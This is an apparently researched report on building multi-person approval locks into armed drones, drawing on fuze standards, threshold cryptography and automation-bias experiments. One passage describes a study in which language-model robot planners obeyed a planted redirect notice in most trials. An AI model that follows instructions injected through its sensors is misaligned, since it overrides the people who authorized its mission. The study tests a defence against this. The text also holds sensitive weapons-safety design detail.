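Fuze designers were trying to stop explosives from going off early long before anyone built robotic guns. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a US Army presentation, fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to go off unintentionally. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent "environments" before a fuze could arm.

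An environment here is a physical condition that a munition meets in use and hardly ever elsewhere. An artillery shell accelerates violently in the barrel and then spins, so one lock in its fuze can respond to the acceleration and another to the spin. A crate falling off a truck may jolt the shell sharply but will not spin it thousands of times a minute.

The US standard for fuze design, MIL-STD-1316, requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming on its own. The two must respond to different environments. Speed and acceleration do not count as different, because one produces the other. An older edition, MIL-STD-1316E, allows no more than one safety failure in a million fuzes before the arming sequence intentionally begins.

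The standard discourages reliance on second-hand evidence. The *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a set of training slides, describes a proposed missile fuze that would arm after an intent-to-launch signal, the unplugging of the missile's cable, and a report from the guidance computer that an accelerometer had measured 10 g for eight seconds. The slides treat the proposal as invalid, even though a missile that accelerated so hard for so long would be travelling at almost 800 metres per second. The possible reasons they list include that a launch signal and an unplugged cable are events rather than environments, and that the fuze does not sense the acceleration itself.

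A human approval is also an event, so by the same reasoning three authenticated approvals would not replace either of a fuze's two environments, however strong the cryptography. The fuze's sensors can supply evidence that the munition has left the people who launched it, while the approvals are evidence that other people want it to explode. A drone-carried munition needs both, in series, so that neither can override the other. The fuze still protects the launch crew if an approver presses the button too early, but it would not prevent an explosion over a village during normal flight, when the approval requirement is the only safeguard.

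A small drone gives a fuze little to sense. A quadcopter takes off gently, and an airspeed sensor could respond in much the same way on a truck in the wind. Free fall is the one good arming signal for a dropped grenade. A grenade falls for less than half a second from a table one metre high and about three seconds from 50 metres, so a fuze that waits for two seconds of free fall would not arm during most clumsy handling. It would still arm if the drone released the grenade by accident over friendly troops, so the release mechanism needs a lock too. A one-way drone gives the fuze less to sense, because it flies under power until it hits something and is never in free fall.

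Soldiers may also want to recover a drone that has not found a target, so its fuze has to be able to become safe again. An artillery fuze never has to do this. The US military's fuze standards group has written new guidelines, JOTP-057, for remotely controlled fuzes. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) describes the guidelines' purpose as "safe and recoverable" fuzing for lethal drones. A NATO counterpart was due for ratification in September 2026. The current edition of MIL-STD-1316, revision F, dates from 2017, and work on its successor has started.

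### Why three barriers can be little better than one

The case for several barriers rests on multiplication. Suppose each of three barriers fails to block an unauthorized firing signal once in every 1,000 times that it needs to. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion.

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of each barrier's failures come from something that disables all three at once. The chance of that happening is

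0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. Three separate faults might still coincide, but the chance is below one in a billion and makes no visible difference to the total. The shared cause has made the lock about 50,000 times more likely to fail than the first calculation suggested.

This is a common-cause failure, and it means the components' failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied together. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) gives the example of heat, which can make two components fail at once, possibly in different ways. Janow, who chaired the Army's fuze safety review board, distinguishes this from a common-mode failure, in which two components fail in the same way but perhaps for unrelated reasons, as when two switches both jam.

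A designer would gain more by making the barriers more reliable or reducing their shared failures than by adding another barrier. If 5% of failures still had a shared cause, a fourth barrier would leave the result at one in 20,000, while barriers ten times as reliable would improve it to one in 200,000. Cutting the shared portion to 1% would give one in 100,000 without making any individual barrier more reliable. To reach one in a million with the original barriers, the designer would have to ensure that no more than one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause, and proving that would be much harder than adding another switch.

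Adding barriers also increases the chance of blocking a legitimate firing signal. If each barrier wrongly blocks one legitimate signal in 1,000, three in series will block about three in 1,000.

The safety argument in Kongsberg's 2024 patent is optimistic and depends heavily on units failing independently. According to the patent, if the operator's console develops an error, three independent units would have to fail in the same period before the gun could fire unintentionally. If the error is in the control unit or the targeting computer, two would have to fail. But ARM and PALM both start at one console and pass through one control unit on the vehicle, so a power surge or an intruder in that unit might switch on both. Only the targeting software would then be preventing the gun from firing. All three signals also meet in the fire control system, so the arrangement relies on that system's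 existing safety design.

The 2015 application partly addresses this by recommending separate circuits with no common logic for the different barriers, but in its detailed example, all the barriers' messages travel through one secure connection. This is reasonable if a failed connection can only block the gun, but the connection becomes a common cause of failure if someone who controls it can forge all the messages.

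### Building the gate into a drone

The circuit that checks the approvals should have its own processor, both because of the arithmetic and because of the fuze standard. Under the requirements that Janow presented, designers have to isolate a fuze's safety features from the munition's other functions. Any component they can't isolate, including software, counts as part of the fuze and has to meet the standard. If a drone's flight computer also checked the approvals, its software could fall under that rule, and possibly its target-recognition network too. The engineers would then have to show that no credible software failure could compromise the lock, which is feasible for a few hundred lines of code on a small chip but extremely difficult for a neural network with millions of parameters.

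A small drone typically runs everything from one battery, and a hard climb can pull the voltage down far enough to reset its electronics. If the gate and the flight computer restart together, their outputs are unpredictable for the first few milliseconds. Under Janow's requirements, one stored energy source should not, where practical, both remove a lock and arm the device. Giving the gate its own small battery would follow that principle.

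The flight computer may send the gate a request to fire, but it should not be able to move the switch itself or rewrite the gate's program. A designer could easily break this rule by accident, for instance by routing the gate's updates through the flight computer because the two already share a cable. An intruder in the flight computer could then replace the gate's program with one that approves every request. Test modes that let technicians fire the circuit without approvals create a similar way around the gate.

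The firing circuit should be open by default. A spring-loaded switch can hold it open, but such a switch can weld itself shut. In many electronic fuzes, a battery must charge a high-voltage capacitor before the detonator can fire. To guard against a stuck switch, Janow's requirements call for at least three switches, or "energy breaks", in the charging path. At least one must be static, which means that it simply turns on, and at least one must be dynamic, which means that it passes energy only while something keeps switching it on and off. The dynamic switch works through a transformer, which transmits a changing current but blocks a steady one, so the capacitor stops charging if the switch jams in either position. At least two separate logic devices must control the switches, so that one faulty chip cannot operate them all. The gate on a drone could supply the pulses for a dynamic switch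 and stop as soon as an approval expired, but the circuit would also have to drain any charge already in the capacitor.

The barrier can block light instead of electric current. Europe's Ariane 6 rocket carries charges that destroy it if a launch goes wrong, and light in optical fibres sets them off. ESA (2025) describes a Kongsberg safety barrier that blocks the light until the charges are needed. Stray current can't produce a false signal in the fibres. Nammo's *Safe and arm device* describes an electromechanical unit in which a motor moves a barrier between two stable positions and an indicator shows its position. Stable positions are useful on a vibrating vehicle. But a barrier that stays put without power will presumably stay armed if the power fails while it is armed, so a drone's gate would need a spring or some other means of returning it to safe.

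The lock should be as close to the munition as possible. A lock at the ground station cannot stop someone who sends the drone a firing command from elsewhere. A lock at the output of the flight computer can, but it leaves wire between the lock and the detonator, where a crash might introduce a stray voltage or a technician could attach a battery. Putting the lock inside the warhead shortens the exposed wire to a few millimetres. Janow similarly recommends putting the parts that prevent arming into a single device.

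This works for a one-way drone with its own electronic warhead. A quadcopter that drops ordinary hand grenades is harder, because the grenade has a mechanical fuze and no circuit to interrupt. The gate can lock only the release mechanism, so anyone who removes the grenade can still use it. *Combat optimized ballistic remote armament with safety feature* (2024), another US patent, addresses a similar problem in remotely operated guns. It describes a gun for an uncrewed vehicle that will not work once somebody takes it off its mount.

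The lock's location also affects who has to build it. The US military uses many drone designs, some of them homemade, with several types of munition. The National Armaments Consortium, a group of more than 1,200 organizations, is trying to develop common fuzes for them, according to DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026). Its director, Ben Harris, expects that changes to existing, approved systems could reach units in about 12 months, while new fuzes for larger munitions would be more complicated. If a gate were part of a common fuze, engineers could examine one design and use it on many aircraft. But every explosion would destroy a gate, so the gates would have to be cheap.

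## How three people's approvals become one permission to fire

A gate inside a munition receives only messages, so its designer must decide whose approvals count, how the gate combines them, and exactly what they permit. No public source appears to answer all three questions for an armed drone, so this section draws on arms-control proposals, cryptography and research on civilian robots.

### Who the three people could be

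The three people could be an operator, a commander and a reviewer. The operator watches the drone's camera and attests that the object on the screen is, say, an enemy truck, and that the drone is tracking it. The commander attests that they have authority over the weapon and the area, that no friendly troops are close by, and that the attack is worth the harm it may do. The reviewer, who could be a military lawyer or an officer from outside the commander's unit, attests that nothing in the same material shows that the attack would break the law or the rules of engagement.

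These three keyholders are a design choice, and no published proposal seems to assign three keys this way. The reviewer's key would depart most from normal practice, because military lawyers generally advise commanders without holding a veto.

The nearest proposal, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), would require an accountable operator and an accountable commander for every attack by a remotely operated weapon. Codes for their identities might be stored in physical keys, which the two would have to control at all times. The weapon would not operate without the keys. This commander has a harder job than the one in the trio above, because he or she must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must hold fire if the information is too poor for that. The operator must refuse to use a system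 that does not give firm control over what it attacks. But one person may fill both roles, and could then hold both keys. In *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), the two identities are part of a secure record for inspectors to check after an attack, which would not stop the attack itself.

Nuclear practice also separates the decisions. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a rule called "authorization, environment, intent". The president authorizes the weapon's use, the weapon senses the conditions of a real delivery, and the officer commanding the aircraft or ship gives an unambiguous command to use it. Like the president and the officer, a drone's approvers ought to answer different questions, since a person who signs only because a colleague has signed supplies another key without adding any information about whether to fire.

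Existing patents describe parts of such an arrangement. Gun Claims' *Payload platform accountability control system* (2025) summarises a US patent in which a credential can grant permission to access a platform, and separately permission to operate it or to deploy its payload. An army could use this to let an operator fly a drone but not drop its grenade. However, the patent's main claim doesn't require a second person. Similarly, the three signals in *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* need only one operator's confirmation.

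### Three keys on one wire

The simplest way to combine approvals is to put three key-operated switches one after another on the firing wire. Current passes only if all three people turn their keys. The lock has no code to break, and a technician can test it with a battery and a bulb.

Key switches are hard to place. If they are on the drone, the three people have to turn their keys before launch, when nobody has seen a target yet. If they are at the ground station, an intruder with another transmitter can bypass them. A turned key also does not show which target its owner approved.

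Mechanical locks become awkward when the rule requires anything other than everyone's approval. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, quotes a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only if at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, because every possible group of five must face at least one lock that none of them can open, and there are 462 such groups. A 2-of-3 rule is manageable, with three locks and two keys per person, but a designer who wanted five or six possible approvers would soon prefer an arithmetic method.

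### Splitting a secret

Shamir's method divides a secret number into shares so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 of them reveal nothing. A small example shows how. Let the secret be 13, and do all the arithmetic on a clock with 17 hours, numbered 0 to 16, so that 18 counts as 1 and −4 counts as 13. To require three people, a dealer picks two random numbers, here 6 and 2, and forms the curve

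q(x) = 13 + 6x + 2x².

The shares are the curve's values at 1, 2 and 3:

- The operator receives q(1) = 21, which is 4 on the clock.
- The commander receives q(2) = 33, which is 16.
- The reviewer receives q(3) = 49, which is 15.

Three points determine a curve of this type, and the secret is its value at zero. For these three positions, the formula is three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third:

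3 × 4 − 3 × 16 + 15 = −21, which is 13 on the clock.

If the operator and the commander conspire without the reviewer, they can work out that the secret equals the missing share plus 15. But the missing share could be any of the 17 numbers, so the secret could be too, and they have learned nothing about it. Anybody could try all 17 possibilities in this example, so a real secret would be a number of perhaps 77 digits. For a 2-of-3 rule, the dealer would use a straight line instead of the curve, because two points determine a line.

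Cutting a code into pieces would be much weaker, because if three people each held four digits of a twelve-digit code, any two of them together would have only 10,000 combinations left to try.

According to Anderson's chapter, nuclear planning helped inspire this mathematics. From the late 1970s, American planners worried that a Soviet strike on the country's leaders could leave its weapons intact but unusable. They wanted combinations of officials or field commanders to be able to arm the weapons jointly, partly so that firing would still be possible when some people were missing. The chapter gives a hypothetical British rule under which two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon.

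Secret splitting is weakest when the shares are combined. In Shamir's example, a company's cheques need three executives' approval. Each executive has a magnetic card with one share, and a signing machine reads three cards, rebuilds the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine contains no secret between cheques, but anyone who altered it to keep a copy of the key could sign every later cheque alone.

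A drone's designer would have to choose where to rebuild the key. Rebuilding it at the ground station would let someone who broke into one computer capture the key and then approve any attack. Rebuilding it inside the gate would put the whole key on an aircraft that may crash behind enemy lines. Using a different secret for each attack would limit the damage, but somebody would have to create and distribute new shares every time.

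### Signing jointly without assembling the key

Digital signatures let people approve a shot without sending a secret. Each person signs with a private key, and the gate checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to sign. If the gate stores only public keys, anyone who recovers it will find nothing in it that helps them forge an approval.

In a threshold signature, several people's devices each hold a share of one private key and produce one signature together. They do this "without ever reconstructing the keys", as ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026) puts it. The best-documented scheme is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify in detail. It takes two rounds:

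1. Each device generates a pair of random numbers, keeps them secret, and sends a coordinating computer two values derived from them, called commitments.
2. The coordinator sends every device the message and the full list of commitments. Each device uses its key share and its secret random numbers to compute a partial signature. The coordinator adds the partial signatures together.

The result passes the same check as one person's ordinary signature. The coordinator never holds a secret, so an intruder there can block a signature but cannot forge one without enough of the signers. The devices must never reuse their random numbers, because reuse can expose the key. Connolly and colleagues also recommend that signers check each message before signing it. For a drone, an approver's device therefore has to display the message's actual contents. Otherwise a compromised coordinator could show the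 approver a truck and obtain a signature for an attack on a house.

If one trusted dealer creates the key and splits it into shares, that dealer briefly holds the whole key and must then delete it. The devices can avoid this by generating their shares jointly, but the set-up is more complicated.

For three known approvers, three ordinary signatures may be better than one FROST signature. The gate's chip can check three signatures almost as easily as one, and separate signatures show who signed, which matters under a 2-of-3 rule and which a FROST signature does not reveal. FROST's main advantage is size, because it can replace three 64-byte signatures with one of the same type and length. Over a slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second, that cuts the sending time from 0.16 seconds to 0.05, which is hardly worth the complexity.

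A large enough quantum computer would break FROST, as well as the ordinary signatures that FROST imitates. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, is 2,420 bytes. Sending three would take about six seconds on the same radio, while sending one joint signature would take about two. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites cryptographers to submit joint versions of ML-DSA and other methods to NIST, the US standards institute. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* (2026) lists a preview of one such version, called Mithril. NIST scheduled a third round of preview talks for September and October 2026, before the phase for full submissions.

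*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) combines both approaches. Each member of a group signs with an ordinary signature of any type, including a quantum-resistant one, and also contributes a share of a one-time seal tied to the particular operation. The operation proceeds only if both the signatures and the seal are valid, so a thief who has copied every signing key still cannot authorize it. The scheme is a custody system; if adapted for a drone, it would need fresh seal material for every engagement.

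### From request to firing

With three ordinary signatures, one engagement could run as follows.

1. **Request.** The operator marks a truck on the screen. The drone's flight computer sends the gate a description of the proposed attack, including the truck's position and the munition.
2. **Challenge.** The gate generates a random number that it has never used before, attaches it to the description together with the drone's own identity number, and starts a timer. The radio sends this message to all three approvers.
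3. **Replies.** Each approver's device displays the message with the supporting images. If the approver agrees, they unlock the device, which signs the message with a private key that never leaves it.
4. **Verification.** The gate's own processor checks each signature against its stored public keys. It confirms that three different people signed, that they all signed the same message, and that the message contains the current random number.
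5. **Firing.** The gate opens for a few seconds and lets one firing signal through.
6. **Relocking.** The gate deletes the random number and closes, whether or not the drone has fired.

The signed replies together form the authorization token. The gate has to check them itself, because a hacked flight computer could falsely report that three people had approved.

If the code for the fourth step counts signatures without checking whose they are, one person could approve three times. FROST's specification guards against a similar mistake by treating a list with a repeated signer as an error. The devices and the gate must also encode the message in exactly the same way, so that a position or munition type means the same thing on the approver's screen and in the gate.

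The timer protects against approvals that arrive late. Civilian drones have a milder version of this problem. MAVLink, a widely used language for communicating with drones, includes *Arm Authorization*, which lets an outside authority decide whether a drone may start its motors. The documentation recommends a different procedure for an authority that takes a long time to decide, so that the drone doesn't arm at an unexpected moment. A motor that starts unexpectedly could injure someone leaning over the propellers. With a weapon, a late approval could open the gate after the truck has driven into a village.

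### Tying the permission to one attack

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a comparable token for robots whose plans come from a language model. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the region and the time window, and a separate program checks every action against it. In the paper's example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to Station 101 when its camera captures a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103. The robot's planner may follow the notice, but text from a camera cannot change the signed destination. In 240 trials with two language models, the planners followed a planted instruction 109 times, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions.

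A drone needs the same separation between what its sensors may update and what only people may decide. Its camera can report where the approved truck is now, but the onboard software must not be able to replace that truck with another. The gate would make five comparisons:

| Part of the signed message | What the gate compares it with | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | An identity number fixed in the gate | Approvals for one drone firing another |
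| Random number | The number the gate generated for this request | Reuse of recorded approvals |
| Time limit | The gate's own timer | Firing on an approval that has gone stale |
| Place | The drone's measured position and aim | An attack somewhere else |
| Target | Tracking data from the camera | An attack on a different object nearby |

If an enemy records all three replies by radio and transmits them again the next day, the signatures are still genuine, but the replay fails because they cover a random number that the gate has deleted. Sending the recording to another drone also fails, because that drone has its own identity number and has issued its own challenge. The enemy cannot insert a new number into the recording either, because any change to a signed message invalidates its signatures. The gate needs no calendar clock for these checks, since its timer only has to measure the seconds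 since it issued its challenge.

Place and target are harder to check because the gate needs sensors to do it. This is easier when the target is a building or a parked truck, because the approvers can permit an attack within 30 metres of a point and the gate can compare that area with the drone's measured position and aim. But a truck travelling at 50 km/h would go from the centre of that circle to its edge in just over two seconds. A circle wide enough for 20 seconds of driving would have a radius of about 280 metres, which could take in other vehicles and houses.

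For a moving target, the approval has to follow the object. The gate could cancel the approval as soon as the camera software reported that it had lost the target. As with Kongsberg's remotely operated gun, however, the gate would then rely on some of the software it is supposed to restrain. A small independent tracker in the gate would help, but it would add complicated code to the component engineers most need to keep simple. The signed message could include a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the approvers' image. This would later prove which image the three people saw, but not that the same truck was in front of the drone when it fired.

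Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge the same limit. Even if a signature is practically impossible to forge, the system can still fail, for instance because the robot has confused two rooms. The link between the signed description and the physical target is probably the hardest part of a three-person lock to make trustworthy.

### Three of three or two of three

A 3-of-3 rule fails if any one person is unavailable. Suppose that each approver can be reached and can answer in time 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three answer is

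0.95³ = 0.857, or about 86%.

The lock would therefore block about one legitimate attack in seven. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance is

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993, or about 99%.

The price is weaker protection against forged approvals. Suppose that an enemy has compromised each key with a probability of 1%, again independently. The chance of having all three keys is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance of having at least two is

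3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 3 in 10,000. The 2-of-3 rule cuts the rate of blocked attacks by a factor of about 20 and makes a false opening about 300 times as likely.

Other rules avoid some of this trade-off by adding people:

| Rule | Enough approvers answer in time | Enemy has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 95% | 1 in 100 |
| 3-of-3 | 86% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 3 in 10,000 |
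| Commander and either colleague | 94.8% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three roles, each with a deputy | 99.3% | 8 in 1,000,000 |

Giving each role a deputy looks like the best choice if the roles matter. It matches the availability of a 2-of-3 rule with a much lower risk of false opening, and every attack still needs an operator, a commander and a reviewer. However, it requires six trained people on duty instead of three. Under an ordinary 2-of-3 rule, the operator and the reviewer could fire without the commander, which few armies would accept. Shamir described giving senior people more shares, so that a company's president could sign alone, but a weapon's gate would need a rule that nobody can satisfy alone, however senior.

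The International Association for Cryptologic Research used a 3-of-3 rule for its 2025 election, giving each of three trustees one portion of the key needed to decrypt the result so that no two could collude. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how one trustee irretrievably lost his portion and the association had to void the election. This happened even though the people involved were experts and no enemy was jamming their radios. For the rerun, the association was adopting a 2-of-3 rule, according to the journalist Graham Turner. That rule lets the association decrypt the result if one portion is lost, but it also lets two dishonest trustees collude.

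The 95% figure is probably too high for a drone near the front. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined the assumptions behind human approval, which are that the link works, there is time to decide and the operator can give the decision enough attention. If each approver could answer in time in only 70% of cases, a 3-of-3 rule would permit 34% of legitimate attacks and a 2-of-3 rule 78%.

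The assumption of independence is equally doubtful. All three approvals normally reach the drone through the same receiver, so if every failure came from jamming that receiver, they would succeed or fail together. Both rules would then work 95% of the time, and the 2-of-3 rule would give up security without improving reliability. Keys can also share a weakness, such as a flaw in the device that all three approvers use, so the one-in-a-million figure is a best case.

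The calculation also counts a refusal as if the approver had simply not responded. Under a 3-of-3 rule, each approver has a veto, but under a 2-of-3 rule, a reviewer can see children beside the truck and refuse, and the other two can still fire. A designer could add a signed refusal that cancels the request even if two approvals have arrived, but an impatient operator might then disconnect the reviewer before the refusal gets through. Disconnecting the reviewer would not work under a 3-of-3 rule, because the drone could not fire without that reviewer's approval.

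### How long approval takes

A small processor can check three signatures in a fraction of a second, but people take much longer to decide whether to approve. Suppose a message takes one second each way, the operator needs 6 seconds to decide, the commander 10 and the reviewer 20, and the target is a truck moving at 50 km/h.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Total | Truck travels |
|---|---|---|---|
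| One after another | 8 + 12 + 22 | 42 seconds | 580 metres |
| Operator first, then the other two together | 8 + 22 | 30 seconds | 420 metres |
| All three together | 20 + 2 | 22 seconds | 310 metres |
| All three together, first two approvals suffice | 10 + 2 | 12 seconds | 170 metres |

Sequential approval saves the commander and the reviewer from considering requests that the operator has already rejected. It also lets each of them read the previous person's reasons, though this may make them less likely to disagree. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which humans authorized an AI agent's work, currently requires people to approve in sequence. A planned version will let any M of N people approve at the same time. HDP only records permission and leaves enforcement to other software, so it could document a drone's approvals but not serve as the lock.

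When the three people decide at the same time, approval takes as long as the slowest of them, so training the operator to decide three seconds faster doesn't help if another approver is slower. Signing jointly with FROST would add another exchange of messages, but the approvers' devices could complete the first round before any target appeared, because that round does not involve the target.

The delay also determines the gate's time limit. In this example, a 30-second limit would allow simultaneous approval but reject every sequential one. Extending the limit to 60 seconds would allow sequential approval too, but the drone could then act on approvals when the scene may have changed.

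With several drones, requests start to queue. A reviewer who needs 20 seconds for each decision can handle three a minute, so if twelve drones found targets at once, answering them all would take four minutes. The American military is moving toward fewer operators per drone. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* describes software from the defence company Anduril that lets one person direct a team of uncrewed systems. An army that wanted three approvers for every shot would have to either employ many more people or reserve the lock for weapons that rarely fire.

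### Keys that the weapon makes for itself

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a safety switch for autonomous weapons that also uses keys, but the weapon generates them from its own sensor data. Each time the weapon senses a possible target, it creates a "codified key", a record of the weapon's and target's identity numbers, the time, the target's observed characteristics, and whether the weapon has classed the target as hostile or friendly and as a combatant or a civilian. The key then activates one of 14 switching rules.

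Several of these rules restrain the weapon. One forbids attacks that break the laws of war, another stops an attack on someone who has surrendered, and another aborts if the key contains errors. If a key activates two rules at once, the weapon takes no action and waits for a new key. But three rules let it attack without human approval: a pre-programmed attack, an attack on the source of hostile action, and a "Gotcha" rule for a target that the weapon has learned to classify as hostile. Only one rule gives a human operator the option to carry out the attack.

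Musandu's keys cannot serve as a human gate because they depend on the software's judgment, which a human gate is supposed to check. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, it produces a key marked "hostile", and the lock opens. An enemy could therefore open the lock by fooling the camera, without stealing anything. Musandu anticipates "induced attacks", in which deception or tampering releases the weapon. He also leaves judgments about military necessity, and about proportionality in the wider operation, to the people who deploy the weapon, who make them before it has found anyone.

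The contents of a codified key are still useful, because the identity numbers, time-stamp and observed characteristics of the target are much the same information three approvers would need in a request. If the weapon sent them that record and the gate waited for their signatures, the record would describe the proposed attack without also authorizing it.

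## Whether three approvers catch more errors than one

If nobody has stolen or borrowed a device, three valid signatures show who the approvers were and that they consented, but not whether any of them looked at the image long enough to notice, for example, that a targeted truck was an ambulance. An approver who studies the image for 20 seconds and one who taps the screen while talking to a colleague produce equally valid signatures.

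Whether three approvers catch mistakes depends on how each behaves when a machine has already suggested an answer and two colleagues are also checking it. No published experiment appears to have tested three people approving drone attacks. The nearest evidence comes from flight simulators, inspection tasks and image-identification exercises.

### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because no alert appeared, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction despite contradictory information. For someone approving drone attacks, the main danger is a commission error, such as agreeing when the software labels a tractor as a tank.

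*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and displayed instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and they missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without an aid missed 0.18. The aid also displayed six wrong instructions, and they followed an average of 3.92. It still raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, so removing it would have caused more errors than it prevented.

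A second experiment, published in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions (commission errors) and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events (omission errors). A second person made no significant difference to either number. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help, and neither did telling students that they must check. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors.

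Only the pilot in these pairs pressed the response buttons. The co-pilot, who also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, could only speak up. With a separate key, the co-pilot could have blocked a wrong response without persuading anyone, but would still have had to notice the error. An approver with other work to do may be just as distracted.

Professional pilots make the same mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulator research in which a false message announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they later said such a message was not enough evidence on its own.

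Military training may make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so part of the difference could come from greater familiarity with AI.

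The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experimenters had randomized whether the advice was correct, so the description had no bearing on its accuracy. A label such as "combat-proven" on an approver's screen could have the same effect.

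*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people on a harder task. They saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of the images had been marked. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided whether to fire a simulated missile. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their answers, and accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance.

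Kahn and colleagues' estimates come from rounds in which participants could check the advice against visible features of the aircraft, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. This may plausibly explain the large gap between the results, although the two experiments also measured slightly different things. If so, approvers with a clear view of the target would resist bad advice much better than approvers with a blurred still, and three people with the same blurred still might all follow the bad advice.

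Having the software explain its suggestion does not reliably help approvers catch its mistakes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong AI suggestions misled participants with previous AI experience in 32.3% of disagreements, and those without it in 40.2%. One kind of explanation made the AI more persuasive without helping people recognize its mistakes. Some participants who saw it switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%).

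Real approvers might still do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their real work. An officer who is accountable for a death has a stronger reason to look carefully than someone completing an online survey, but has probably had less time and less sleep.

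### Why more checkers can mean less checking

After the September 11 attacks, the United States rushed extra guards to its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that such efforts could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses aircraft engines to explain shared failures. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the whole aircraft. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the terrorists. This risk applies only partly to a weapon's lock, because a corrupt third approver creates a new way to unlock the weapon if any two of the three can approve, but not if all three must.

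Sagan's next concern was that people leave the checking to others, which psychologists call social loafing. Donald Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, yet nobody noticed switches that were apparently upside down. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews experiments that measured the effect directly. In a simulated chemical plant, people checked automated decisions less often when they had a partner. In one study, between them, two partners covered no more of the decisions than one person working alone.

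Safeguards can also encourage people to take risks. A commander might propose attacks on vaguer targets because two other people will have to approve them. Strategic Air Command reasoned similarly when it let one member of a missile crew sleep because there was a coded lock. Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument, in which shared failures made security worse and loafing made it less efficient. Extra risk-taking did not backfire by itself, though it left the system vulnerable to a shared failure. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but it gives little evidence of how strong these effects are among real guards.

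Matthew Bunn (2004) made that objection to Sagan's own figures in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition would lower everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, so it would never reach zero. If each guard has a separate chance of stopping an attack, three guards would do better than one under either assumption, stopping 83% of attacks under Sagan's and 90% under Bunn's. But two guards would stop 84% under Sagan's, so adding a third would not help.

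Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can post guards in pairs or threes, so that no insider is alone. The Russian forces that guard nuclear weapons use a three-person rule. He suggested settling the argument with exercises in which mock attackers test guard forces of different sizes. An army could test approvers in the same way.

### Three people looking at one picture

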